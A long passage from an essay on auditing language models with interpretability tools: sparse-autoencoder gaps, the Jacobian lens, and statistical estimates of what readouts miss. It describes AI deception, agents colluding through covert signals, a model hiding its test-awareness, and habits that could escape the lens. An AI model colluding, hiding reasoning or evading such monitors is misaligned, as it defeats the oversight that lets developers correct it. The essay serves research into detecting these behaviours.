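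Larger dictionaries may also fail to remove part of the error. Engels and colleagues split the error into the part that the regression could predict and the remainder. In the middle layers, the predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the remainder stayed about the same as long as the number of active features did not change much. They also trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the remainder left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were somewhat less interpretable. These differences are modest, but they suggest that the remainder contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could learn.

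The model uses the remainder, so it isn't harmless noise. When the researchers added either part of the error back to the rebuilt activations, the model regained lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size.

Auditors can compute a dictionary's reconstruction error on every token, so they can find the passages it reconstructs badly, though not which concept is missing. They could send those passages to a different readout or to a person. This wouldn't catch every miss, since a dangerous concept that is only weakly active adds little to the error.

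### Features that don't fire when they should

A dictionary can also miss some occurrences of a concept it has a feature for. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in a Gemma 2 dictionary that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most words that start with S, but not on "short". The model could spell "short", and a plain probe on the same activations detected that it starts with S.

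The dictionary had another feature for the word "short", and that feature represented the first letter instead. Its direction included a small component of "starts with S". When the researchers removed that component, the feature no longer significantly affected the model's answer about the first letter. They call this absorption, because a specific feature absorbs part of a general one.

The penalty on active features explains why an SAE's feature for a general concept can fail to activate when a more specific one is present. Suppose the activation for "short" contains two concepts, "starts with S" and "the word short", at right angles and each with a strength of 1. Two separate features would incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them would incur about 1.41 and rebuild the activation equally well. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy setting with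 four features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE learned a version of the general feature that did not activate whenever the specific one was present.

Absorption reduces the share of occurrences that the dictionary detects, and an auditor can't easily guess from the feature's description which ones are missed. It doesn't lower the share of variance explained, because the rebuilt activation is no worse, or the count of concepts, because both concepts have features.

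Suppose an audit team searches transcripts with a feature described as "deception". Hiding a failed test from a code reviewer is a special case of deception, so the dictionary might have a separate feature for it, with a description such as "test results in code review". The deception feature could then fire on dozens of other lies but not on this one. The team would have good evidence that the feature works, and nothing in their results would show that it misses this case.

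Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They tested only first letters, where the right answer is known, so the rate could be quite different for a concept like deception. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. A larger dictionary covers more rare concepts, but it may therefore detect fewer occurrences of general ones.

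### Harmful intent

The Google DeepMind interpretability team was disappointed with SAEs partly because of a test it published in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They counted a prompt as harmful even if a jailbreak had stopped the model from refusing it.

The team took harmful and harmless requests from public collections and made them harder to tell apart by adding jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests and putting some harmful text inside innocent requests, such as a request to count the words. The training set had 4,046 examples. The first test used 1,014 similar examples, and the second used 3,850 examples from other collections, with jailbreaks and innocent requests that were absent from training.

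Each classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5. A plain linear probe scored 1.0 on the training examples and the first test, and 0.999 on the second test. Classifiers that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. Those that used about 20 features could, and did well on the first test, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the second.

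The team had expected the SAE features to do better on the second test. They thought a probe might pick up accidental differences between the collections, while a few meaningful features would capture what harmful prompts have in common.

Some of the information was missing from the rebuilt activations altogether. A probe that Smith and colleagues trained on them scored about 0.05 lower on the second test than a probe on the original activations. It would misorder roughly one pair of prompts in 20, compared with one in 1,000 or fewer for the other probe. On examples like those in training, the difference in score was below 0.003, so an auditor who tested the dictionary only on familiar prompts would have seen almost no loss.

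Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half of the gap between SAE features and the probe. The original SAEs had learned from general text rather than the model's own chats, so this half seems to come from too few examples. For the rest, the team suggests that the SAE may have missed or distorted some of the concepts that make up harmful intent. They also suggest that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe works by combining many other concepts and even a perfect dictionary would have no entry for it.

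Marks, an interpretability researcher who replied to the post, doubts that the test is a good measure of how complete a dictionary is. Even if an SAE found every concept in the model, classifiers built on a few of its features might not handle new data better than a plain probe. Another reader pointed out that the people who label the data decide what "harmful intent" means, and the model may use a slightly different concept. Nanda, a co-author, answered that a small shortfall would have been acceptable, but one this large suggests the SAEs didn't find the right concepts.

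Marks is right that the SAE's losing to a probe doesn't prove the SAE missed the concept, because the probe had thousands of labelled examples and the SAE had none. It is better evidence that a probe did worse on the rebuilt activations than on the originals, since both probes had the same labels. The reason may not matter much to an auditor, who would have missed many harmful prompts by looking for one clear "harmful intent" feature, even though the information was in the activations and a simple probe could detect it.

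The SAEs did help the team clean its data. One feature that separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts included questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before training the probe, so the SAE contributed to the probe's score. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods could also expose flaws like this. It also tested SAE-based classifiers in a range of difficult settings and found that adding them to a set of standard methods didn't consistently improve results.

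Smith and colleagues thought some of the SAEs' faults might be fixable, and cited a newer type, Matryoshka SAEs, which seem to reduce absorption considerably. But Matryoshka SAEs were among the three types that recovered only 7–9% of the features in the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, so a design that reduces absorption can still miss features for other reasons.

### Dictionaries aimed at a danger

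If rarity causes many of the gaps, auditors can train a dictionary on text in which the concepts of interest are common. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) did this for physics and for toxic language in *Decoding Dark Matter*. For physics, they used about 9,200 tokens from physics papers to find 13.9 million tokens of similar text in a large general collection. They then trained an existing SAE further on that text. Its features covered many more of the rare physics terms than those of an SAE trained further on the general collection.

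They also tried a loss that gives extra weight to the examples the SAE rebuilds worst:

tilted loss = (1/t) × log(average of e^(t × loss))

Suppose 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one unusual example has a loss of 5. The ordinary average is 1.04, so reducing the unusual example's loss barely lowers the average. With t = 2, the tilted loss is about 2.7, and the excess over 1 comes from that single example. Muhamed and colleagues report that training with the tilted loss improves the detection of rare concepts but makes the features less precise.

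Researchers took a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, and removed its gender-related features. With a specialised dictionary, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose by 12.5%. They mention detecting deception as a possible use, but didn't test it.

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) went further towards a dictionary for safety. They trained SAEs for a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on text about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. To find relevant features, they wrote 10,000 pairs of prompts that were as similar as possible except that only one contained a risky concept, and looked for features that fired mainly on the risky versions. They identified 1,758 safety-related features, each with a written explanation.

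They also compared dictionaries of the same size with different numbers of active features. The table shows the results for one part of one layer.

| Active features per token | Rebuild error | Safety-related features found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The dictionary with by far the lowest reconstruction error had no safety-related features. Weng and colleagues explain that safety topics make up a small part of what the model represents, and that dictionaries with more active features devote more of their entries to common concepts. The number of safety-related features found depends on the researchers' thresholds, but a team that chose its dictionary by reconstruction error would have picked the worst one for finding them.

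Even within its four topics, the dictionary has gaps. The researchers asked the model about 20 pornographic websites and found three features that tracked its judgement that a site was for adults. The model was just as confident that OnlyFans was for adults, but the three features hardly fired. The model may have relied on features the researchers hadn't identified, or it may connect the site with adult content in some other way.

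We also can't calculate coverage from the number 1,758, because nobody knows how many safety-related concepts the model has. The four topics mostly concern what users ask for. Weng and colleagues list self-replication and deceptive alignment (a model pretending to share its developers' goals) among the subjects for later work. These are the dangers developers most want to look for inside a model, but they are harder to target. The method needs example prompts with and without the concept, and it is easier to write a prompt about terrorism than one that makes a model plan to deceive its developers.

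### Rare concepts and dangerous ones

These studies give strong evidence that the gaps are systematic. Dictionaries tend to miss concepts that are rare in their training text, and the harmful-intent and absorption results show that a concept's structure can also make it hard to capture.

Dangerous concepts are not always rare, though. People write a great deal about lying, crime and computer security, and the Sonnet dictionaries had features for deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code. Most rare concepts, such as purple underparts, are harmless. But a topic can be common while the dangerous version of it is rare. *Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that knowing about lies is different from telling them, so a feature that fires on stories about liars may not show that the model is lying.

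Suppose a model intends to leave a security hole in one response out of a million, and the intention is active on 100 of that response's 1,000 tokens, or one token in 10 million overall. If the rule from Sonnet carries over, a dictionary trained on such responses would need roughly 10 million live features to have an even chance of including one for this intention. If the intention arises in one response out of 100 million, the dictionary would need about a billion. Auditors could make the intention more common in the training text by collecting responses that contain it, but they would need to have found the behaviour already.

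This evidence does not show that dictionaries miss concepts because the concepts are dangerous. The harmful-intent test, for example, did not include a harmless concept of similar frequency and complexity, and the SAEs might have done just as badly on sarcasm. Researchers could test whether danger matters by training pairs of equally rare and equally complex behaviours into planted-fault models, one harmful and one harmless, and checking whether dictionaries miss the harmful ones more often. If dictionaries miss both equally often, auditors can estimate coverage of a dangerous concept from coverage of harmless concepts with similar frequency and complexity. They would need to repeat the test for any model that a developer has trained or selected using the same dictionary.

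## Whether dangerous reasoning has to pass through the readable part

A readout can miss most of what a model represents and still detect most dangerous reasoning, if it shows the part the model plans with. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) is the best candidate for such a readout. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that the few concepts the J-lens shows are the ones a model can report, hold in mind and reason with. The paper compares them to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a small shared store whose contents many separate brain processes can use.

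### How the J-lens turns an activation into words

Suppose one activation in the middle of a model changed slightly. The J-lens is based on how much that would change the model's later output. For a given prompt, researchers compute the answer as a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final layer's activation changes for a small change in each number of the earlier one. They do this for the same position in the text and for every later position, then average the tables over all these positions and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text. For layer ℓ, the result is

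J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), for all positions t′ at or after t

To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's own last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

scores = W × norm(J h)

where norm rescales the numbers and W is the table of weights the model uses to choose its next token. The tokens with the highest scores are the readout.

The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to say a word from an effect in one context. Suppose strengthening one direction raises the score of "Paris" by 0.2 in each of 1,000 prompts, while strengthening another raises it by 5 in a single prompt and has no effect in the rest. The averages are 0.2 and 0.005, so the lens links only the first direction strongly to "Paris". This could be a problem for an auditor, because a direction that promotes a revealing word only after a rare trigger would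 also have a small average effect.

The lens gives each token its own direction. A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so a mixture of enough token directions could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as everything that a few token directions can express with positive weights, usually at most 25 of them. An activation then splits into two parts:

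h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₂₅v₂₅ + remainder

where each v is a token's direction and each a is its strength.

The J-space part holds at most 10% of a layer's variance and a median of 6–7% of a single concept's direction. The 10% figure excludes the variance that the same number of random directions would explain. Typically, 25 token directions are active at once, counted until adding another improves the rebuilt activation no more than adding a random direction would.

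The readout holds fewer separate ideas than words. When a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were in the readout at any point, and only one or two at a single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, the readout soon included nearly all 80 words on the list, including words the model had not yet read. A word in the readout may therefore only be related to what the model is thinking about, which can cause a false alarm.

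### What swapping and removing J-space content changes

To test whether the model uses this content, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of two tokens' directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged. On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swapping that step for a random alternative produced the answer that fit the alternative 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

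Swapping the middle step, the animal, took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the model first works out the animal and then looks up its number of legs. If the "spider" direction just contained a little of "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The researchers also found directions for the middle steps without using the J-lens, and split each one into its J-space part and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%. When they also held the concept's J-space strengths fixed, so that the remainder couldn't affect them, swapping the remainder changed the answer in 6% of trials.

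Other tasks don't depend on the J-space in this way. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence.

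The result was similar for line lengths. The model broke lines at about the right width with no numbers in the readout, and swapping numbers didn't move the breaks. When the model was asked for the line's length, numbers appeared in the readout and swapping them changed the answer. The model had the information in both cases, but an auditor using the J-lens would have seen it only in the second.

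In the broadest test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, across a range of layers, while sparing those for words the model was about to say. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy fell close to zero on questions with an unspoken middle step. The model did nearly as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge tests, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. It still wrote fluently, but it did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets. Its performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it then had less to hold in the J-space.

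### The argument and its weakest step

These results suggest a reason to trust a readout that misses over 90% of the variance. To deceive someone in an unfamiliar situation, a model has to combine facts about who is watching, what they know and what they would believe, and combining facts in new ways uses the J-space. So a planned deception should appear at least partly in the J-space, and an auditor who reads it has a good chance of catching the plan. The rest of the variance would mostly hold grammar and bookkeeping, as Gurnee and colleagues found when they looked at SAE features that don't align with the J-space.

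The argument would make the J-lens's detection rate much higher than its coverage. If a is the share of dangers that use the J-space, the detection rate is

s = a × (rate for dangers that use it) + (1 − a) × (rate for the others)

Suppose the lens reveals 80% of the dangers that use the J-space and 5% of the others, with the usual 5% false-alarm rate. If 90% of dangers use the J-space, the lens reveals about 73% of all dangers (s), and a clean reading lowers a 10% chance of danger to 3.1%. If only half of dangers use it, s is about 43%, and a clean reading lowers the chance only to 6.3%.

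The weakest step is the claim that planned deception is the kind of reasoning that uses the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that an automatic task could be defined as one that does not depend on the J-space. All non-automatic reasoning would then use the J-space by definition, but someone would still have to find out whether planned deception is automatic. The researchers admit they cannot predict whether an arbitrary task depends on the J-space. I doubt many people would have guessed that translation does but spotting a foreign sentence does not.

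In the most relevant experiment, the researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, but did not train its behaviour in the tasks themselves. They then had it report on work in which an agent had planted a fake software bug. The training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, but the score rose to 0.22 when they removed the directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection. In a second test, with hidden instructions to deceive users, the training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the directions for such words raised it only to 0.23. The rest of that improvement may have depended on other words in the J-space, or on something the lens doesn't capture.

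Removing content also can't show what the model was doing with it. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, consider a network in which one module stores who holds the football and another stores where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the first module might send a name, which the second uses to look up the location, or it might already have the location and send that. Cutting the connection ruins the answer in both cases. He and Wu distinguish the two explanations by replacing the message with one from another input, chosen so that the explanations predict different answers.

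The spider experiment is closer to He and Wu's transplant than to a cut connection, since the model had to supply the ant's six legs itself. The swaps are therefore better evidence than the removals that the model reasons with J-space content. He and Wu worked mainly with small, purpose-built networks, but two of these differed only in training data, and one sent finished answers while the other combined facts. This suggests that a finding about one Claude model may not hold for the next. If a language model worked out a plan elsewhere and sent only the conclusion through its J-space, an auditor might see the decision without the reasoning behind it.

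### Plans that the lens could miss

Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as an approximate and incomplete picture of the workspace, and say they are not comfortable claiming that every sophisticated plan must show up in it. One reason is that the lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, and another is that it lists words without showing how they are related. A readout of "reviewer", "deceive" and "user" could mean that the model plans to deceive a reviewer, suspects a user of doing so, or is following a story about someone else.

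In one of the outside commentaries Anthropic invited, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish the J-space from the model's actual workspace, which might include separate concepts for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted upon. They find strong evidence for a set of accessible concepts, but are not convinced that these concepts form a single system. If the concepts reach the rest of the model by many separate routes, a lens that works well on arithmetic and general knowledge might not work for plans. In the opening comment of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache point out that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour. They suspect that something similar happens in the J-space, although they say this is not yet well documented.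 If so, an auditor might read an innocent reason that had little to do with what the model did.

Harmful habits are the most serious gap. Learner drivers have to think about every gear change until practice makes it automatic. Similarly, a model might at first have to work out how to tamper with a test, but after thousands of rewarded attempts do so without involving the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. The evidence so far is mixed, since the lens still listed words such as "fake" and "secretly" in a planted-fault model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. Training against the lens would add to the danger, because it could reward the model for making a harmful plan so habitual that the lens can no longer read it.

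Models don't seem very good at keeping a concept out of the J-space on request. When Gurnee and colleagues told models to ignore a concept while copying a sentence, it appeared in the readout more often than when they gave no instruction, though less often than when they told the models to think about it. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence without thinking about a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The forbidden concept nearly always appeared, as did words about failure in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%. This is encouraging, but a model that had learned during training to hide a concept might do much better than one that had only been asked to.

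### Replications and better lenses

Nanda, who also wrote one of the invited comments, finds the evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming, and expects the J-lens to be "useful (but limited)". He expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms, and would use it mainly to suggest explanations for strange behaviour. He also argues that the lens could miss a hidden plan. When many circuits use a concept, a shared direction is useful because they can all find the concept in the same place. But if only one circuit produces a concept and only one other reads it, as could happen in a narrow harmful behaviour, they could use a private direction that the lens might not show.

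Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated some of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The lens found the expected concepts in foreign-language prompts and misspelled words, but the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the setup or because the model is less capable. For questions with an unspoken middle step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, so the result doesn't show that the model reasoned in two steps. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. Another attempt, described in the post *J-Lens*, failed on GPT-2, where the J-lens did worse than the logit lens, an older method that applies the model's last step directly to a middle layer. GPT-2 is small and old, so this result is weak evidence about Claude, but it suggests auditors should check the lens on each new model.

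The readout depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as 什么意思 ("what meaning"), and the Qwen team found that these appeared in the readout when the model read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Steering the model away from them made it miss puns more often. Nanda suspects that English-language models have a similar concept, but the ordinary J-lens can't show it because they have no single token for it.

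Training can also change what enters the J-space. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied a small model that runs the same layers several times. In the original model, the language of a passage was easier to read from the J-space when the task required it. After further training on reasoning, the language was easy to read whether or not the task required it. The paper treats this as a lead to follow up, since it comes from a single comparison.

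Some of the gaps come from the lens, and researchers have already narrowed them. For example, J-lens output is mostly unreadable in the early layers, at least partly because errors build up as the Jacobians are calculated backward through the layers. *R-Lens* describes a small change to the calculation that prevents this. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the new lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the J-lens. On the name "Verona", it ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the J-lens never ranked it in the top 1,000. The improvement matters less for an audit than these results suggest, because most concepts in early layers reappear later, where the J-lens can show them.

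Averaging is another source of error. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that most of the signal in the Jacobians comes from a small share of position pairs and the rest is noise, and proposed keeping only the strongest pairs. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which Anthropic announced in October 2026. They sort a layer's activations into clusters, compute a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combine the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the noisy clusters. They also add the R-lens correction and filter out meaningless tokens. On their tests, the J++ lens showed the middle steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens, though they describe the work as preliminary. The J++ lens still lists single tokens, and a better average can't reveal a habit that doesn't use the J-space.

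### What would refute the argument

The argument would fail if a model planned a harmful act and left no trace of the plan in its J-space. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) looked for such traces in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*. They privately instructed pairs of AI agents to work together to undermine a task they shared with two honest agents. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluders had words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in their J-space readouts, compared with 33 when the same agents had honest instructions.

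With a 10% prior, those rates would put the chance of collusion at 2.3% after a clean reading and only 22% after an alarm. Remorse alone appeared in 51 colluders and 3 honest agents, which would put the chance at 5.3% after a clean reading and 65% after an alarm. The J-lens words are fairly informative here, but these agents had just read instructions to collude, so some of the words may echo the prompt.

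A second experiment avoids most of that problem. One agent made innocent-sounding remarks at a card table to tell another whether the count was "hot" or "negative". When Molinari and Bettineschi swapped those two words in the receiving agent's J-space, it mistook 57% of negative hands for hot ones, compared with 2% without the swap. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect, so the receiving agent seems to decode the signal through its J-space.

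The 14 colluders with no suspicious words don't refute the argument, because the researchers read only one position and looked for only three groups of concepts. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) describe a harder case in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and to mention neither tests nor the symbol in its written reasoning. The symbol seems to track the belief fairly well. On one set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers normally and in 94% when the model was told in the prompt that this was an evaluation.

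Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations before it appeared, using 22 ways of scoring the J-lens. None predicted it reliably, and neither did ten probes or a model trained to answer questions about activations. All of these tools came from the original model, so some may have worked less well on the one given extra training.

The J-lens clearly missed something here, but the case doesn't involve a plan. The symbol appeared on nearly every question in one multiple-choice test and almost never in simulated workplace scenarios, so the model may have learned to react to the look of an exam question. A model can still do that kind of simple classification after its J-space is removed. The result supports the worry about habits more than it contradicts the claim about planning. But the distinction between habits and planning doesn't much help someone who needs to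 know whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test.

A direct test would need a planted-fault model that can't succeed by habit. For example, each trial might give the model new emails, and it would have to work out from them which reviewer is away and then slip a flaw past the others, without writing down its reasoning. Auditors who didn't know the plan would read the lens at every position. If they found nothing, researchers would remove the J-space content and, as a control, remove an equal amount of random content instead.

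If the sabotage then failed only when the J-space content was missing, the plan had used the J-space but the auditors couldn't read it, which a better lens might fix. If the model could no longer answer questions with an unspoken middle step but still carried out the sabotage, it had planned outside the J-space. The argument would then be wrong for that model, and finding no such plan with the J-lens would be weak evidence that the model didn't have one.

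## How coverage can be estimated without a full list of concepts

An auditor who finds nothing with a readout needs to know how much the readout misses. Researchers could count the London boroughs missing from a dictionary because a list of boroughs exists, but nobody has a list of all the concepts in a language model. Ecologists use the species they have found in a forest to estimate how many they have missed, and programmers do the same with bugs in a program. Auditors could borrow these methods, but each one relies on an assumption that may not hold for a language model.

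### Planted faults

In the 1970s the computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed hiding some known bugs in a program before testing it. If the testers find a certain share of the planted bugs, they assume that they have found the same share of the natural ones:

natural bugs in total ≈ natural bugs found × (bugs planted / planted bugs found)

If testers find 15 of 20 planted bugs and 30 natural ones, they would estimate that the program has 40 natural bugs, 10 of them still hidden.

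This formula doesn't help after a clean reading. The auditors have found no natural faults, so it gives an estimate of zero natural faults, however few of the planted ones they found. They can instead use the planted faults to estimate the detection rate s.

Suppose auditors inspect ten models, each with a planted fault, and find the fault in every one. They could have done this by luck even if s is below 100%. The chance of ten successes in a row is s¹⁰, which is 5% when s is about 74%. So at 95% confidence, the auditors could be missing up to 26% of such faults. The table shows how this limit falls as the number of planted faults rises, if the auditors find them all. The last column uses the same prior (10%) and false-alarm rate (5%) as before.

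| Planted faults, all found | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence | Chance of danger after a clean reading, at that miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.1% |

These figures are pessimistic. If someone first considered every detection rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, then after ten successes they would expect to miss about one flaw in 12. A clean reading would then leave about a 1% chance of danger.

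The table also assumes that each planted fault is a separate test. If the ten faults are variants of two recipes, and a team that can find one variant of a recipe can find the others, then finding all ten counts as only two successes, and the team could be missing up to 78% of flaws.

The assumption most likely to fail is that planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* summarizes a test of this with 17 Pascal programs that all did the same job. The experimenters made 408 versions, each with one planted error, and measured how long each ran on average before it failed. Both planted and natural errors varied widely in how hard they were to find. So planted errors can be as hard to find as natural ones, but the find rate depends on the mix of easy and hard errors.

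Suppose auditors detect 95% of easy flaws and 30% of hard ones. If 90% of planted flaws are easy, the auditors will find 88.5% of the planted flaws. But if only half of naturally occurring dangers are easy, they will find 62.5% of those, and the chance of danger after a clean reading is 4.2%, not 1.3%.

There is some reason to expect a gap in this direction. Researchers have to describe a flaw before they can train a model to have it, so planted flaws are ones that somebody can put into words. Auditors who know that some of the models have flaws may also search harder than they would in a routine audit.

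### Overlap between two dictionaries

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist can catch some, tag them, release them and later catch a second batch. If 30% of the second batch have tags, the first catch was probably about 30% of all the fish. With catches of n₁ and n₂ fish, and m fish in both,

total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

This method, capture-recapture, assumes that every fish is equally likely to be caught. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in large programs.

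Two dictionaries trained separately on the same model could serve as the two catches. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. An SAE has two directions for each feature, one for detecting it and one for adding it to the rebuilt activation. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared only if both directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared.

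That is about 39,300 features, so the formula gives a total of

131,000 × 131,000 / 39,300 ≈ 437,000

On this estimate, each dictionary covers 30% of the features, and the two together cover 51%. If a dangerous concept were drawn at random from the 437,000 features, an auditor using both dictionaries would detect it at most 51% of the time, and a clean reading would leave at least a 5.4% chance of danger.

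Paulo and Belrose didn't use the overlap this way. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses. Their other results support this caution. They trained nine SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on a small model, Pythia 160M. The first two shared 42% of their features, which implies a total of about 78,000. If every feature had the same 42% chance of turning up in another run, only about 1% of an SAE's features would be missing from all eight of the others. The actual figure was about 35%, so the nine SAEs had about 100,000 features that appeared in only one of them, which is more than the estimated total.

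Some features are much easier to find than others. When two dictionaries both find the easy ones and miss the hard ones, they overlap a lot and the estimated total is too low. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this overlap. Under its assumptions, a dictionary recovers the most common features in its training text first, and a larger dictionary recovers the same features plus the next most common ones.

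The experiments fit the theory, although they used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, rather than models that write text. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, and features that occurred more often were more likely to match. Training a second dictionary on different text therefore makes its gaps only partly independent of the first one's.

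The earlier example of a model with 600 common and 400 rare concepts shows how large the error can be. Suppose each of two dictionaries independently finds 90% of the common concepts and 15% of the rare ones. Each then finds 600 concepts, and they have about 495 in common (486 common and 9 rare). The formula gives a total of 727. Auditors would believe that the two dictionaries together had found 97% of the model's concepts, but the true figure is about 70% overall and 28% for the rare concepts.

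In this example, the auditors could correct the error by applying the formula to common and rare features separately. That gives 540² / 486 = 600 common concepts and 60² / 9 = 400 rare ones, which are the correct totals. A real dictionary records how often each feature fires, so auditors could sort features this way. However, an estimate based on nine matches would be very uncertain, and the corrected estimate would still leave out concepts that neither dictionary can find.

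The estimated total can also be too high, because some features are artifacts of a particular training run. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. About 52% of a dictionary's features reappeared in nearly every other run, while about 10% reappeared in almost none. These unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and many responded to spelling, such as words containing "cran". Removing the unstable features had little effect on the rebuilt activations.

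These unstable features did not reappear individually, but as a group they occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run but divided the plane differently each time.

Suppose two dictionaries of 100 features capture the same information. Sixty features match, and the other 40 divide the same region in different ways. The formula gives a total of 167 features, so each dictionary seems to miss 40% of them, although neither misses anything that the other has. The error would be even larger for a network with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on one, most features did not reappear, so the formula would give a huge number of concepts for a network that had learned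 nothing.

Some of the unmatched features seem to represent real concepts, so auditors can't simply throw them out. Paulo and Belrose found one such feature that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary fired on characters inside longer words.

The estimate also depends on how researchers train the dictionary. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Google's Gemma 2 2B, 2% of the features matched those of the 500-million-token SAE after 5 million tokens of training, and 29% did after 50 million. By the capture-recapture formula, the same model's total would be 50 times the size of the dictionary in the first case and 3.4 times in the second. So the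 estimate of 437,000 for Llama isn't reliable as either an upper or a lower limit.

### Kinds that have appeared only once

Another method needs only one sample. In 1953 I. J. Good, who later proved the theorem about free evidence, published a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. It builds on an idea of Alan Turing's:

chance that the next observation is new ≈ f₁ / n

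where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. To see why this works, take any one observation out of the sample and check whether its kind appears among the rest. For f₁ of the n observations it doesn't. So f₁ / n is the share of observations that would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

The statistician Anne Chao later found a way to estimate how many kinds are still unseen. If f₂ kinds have appeared exactly twice, the number of unseen kinds is at least about

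f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Suppose auditors collect 10,000 descriptions of activations from a natural language autoencoder and sort them by their main concept. They find 2,000 kinds, of which 120 appear once and 40 appear twice. The chance that the next description is of a new kind is about 1.2%, and at least 180 kinds are still unseen. The kinds the auditors have seen therefore account for about 98.8% of occurrences, but at most about 92% of all kinds.

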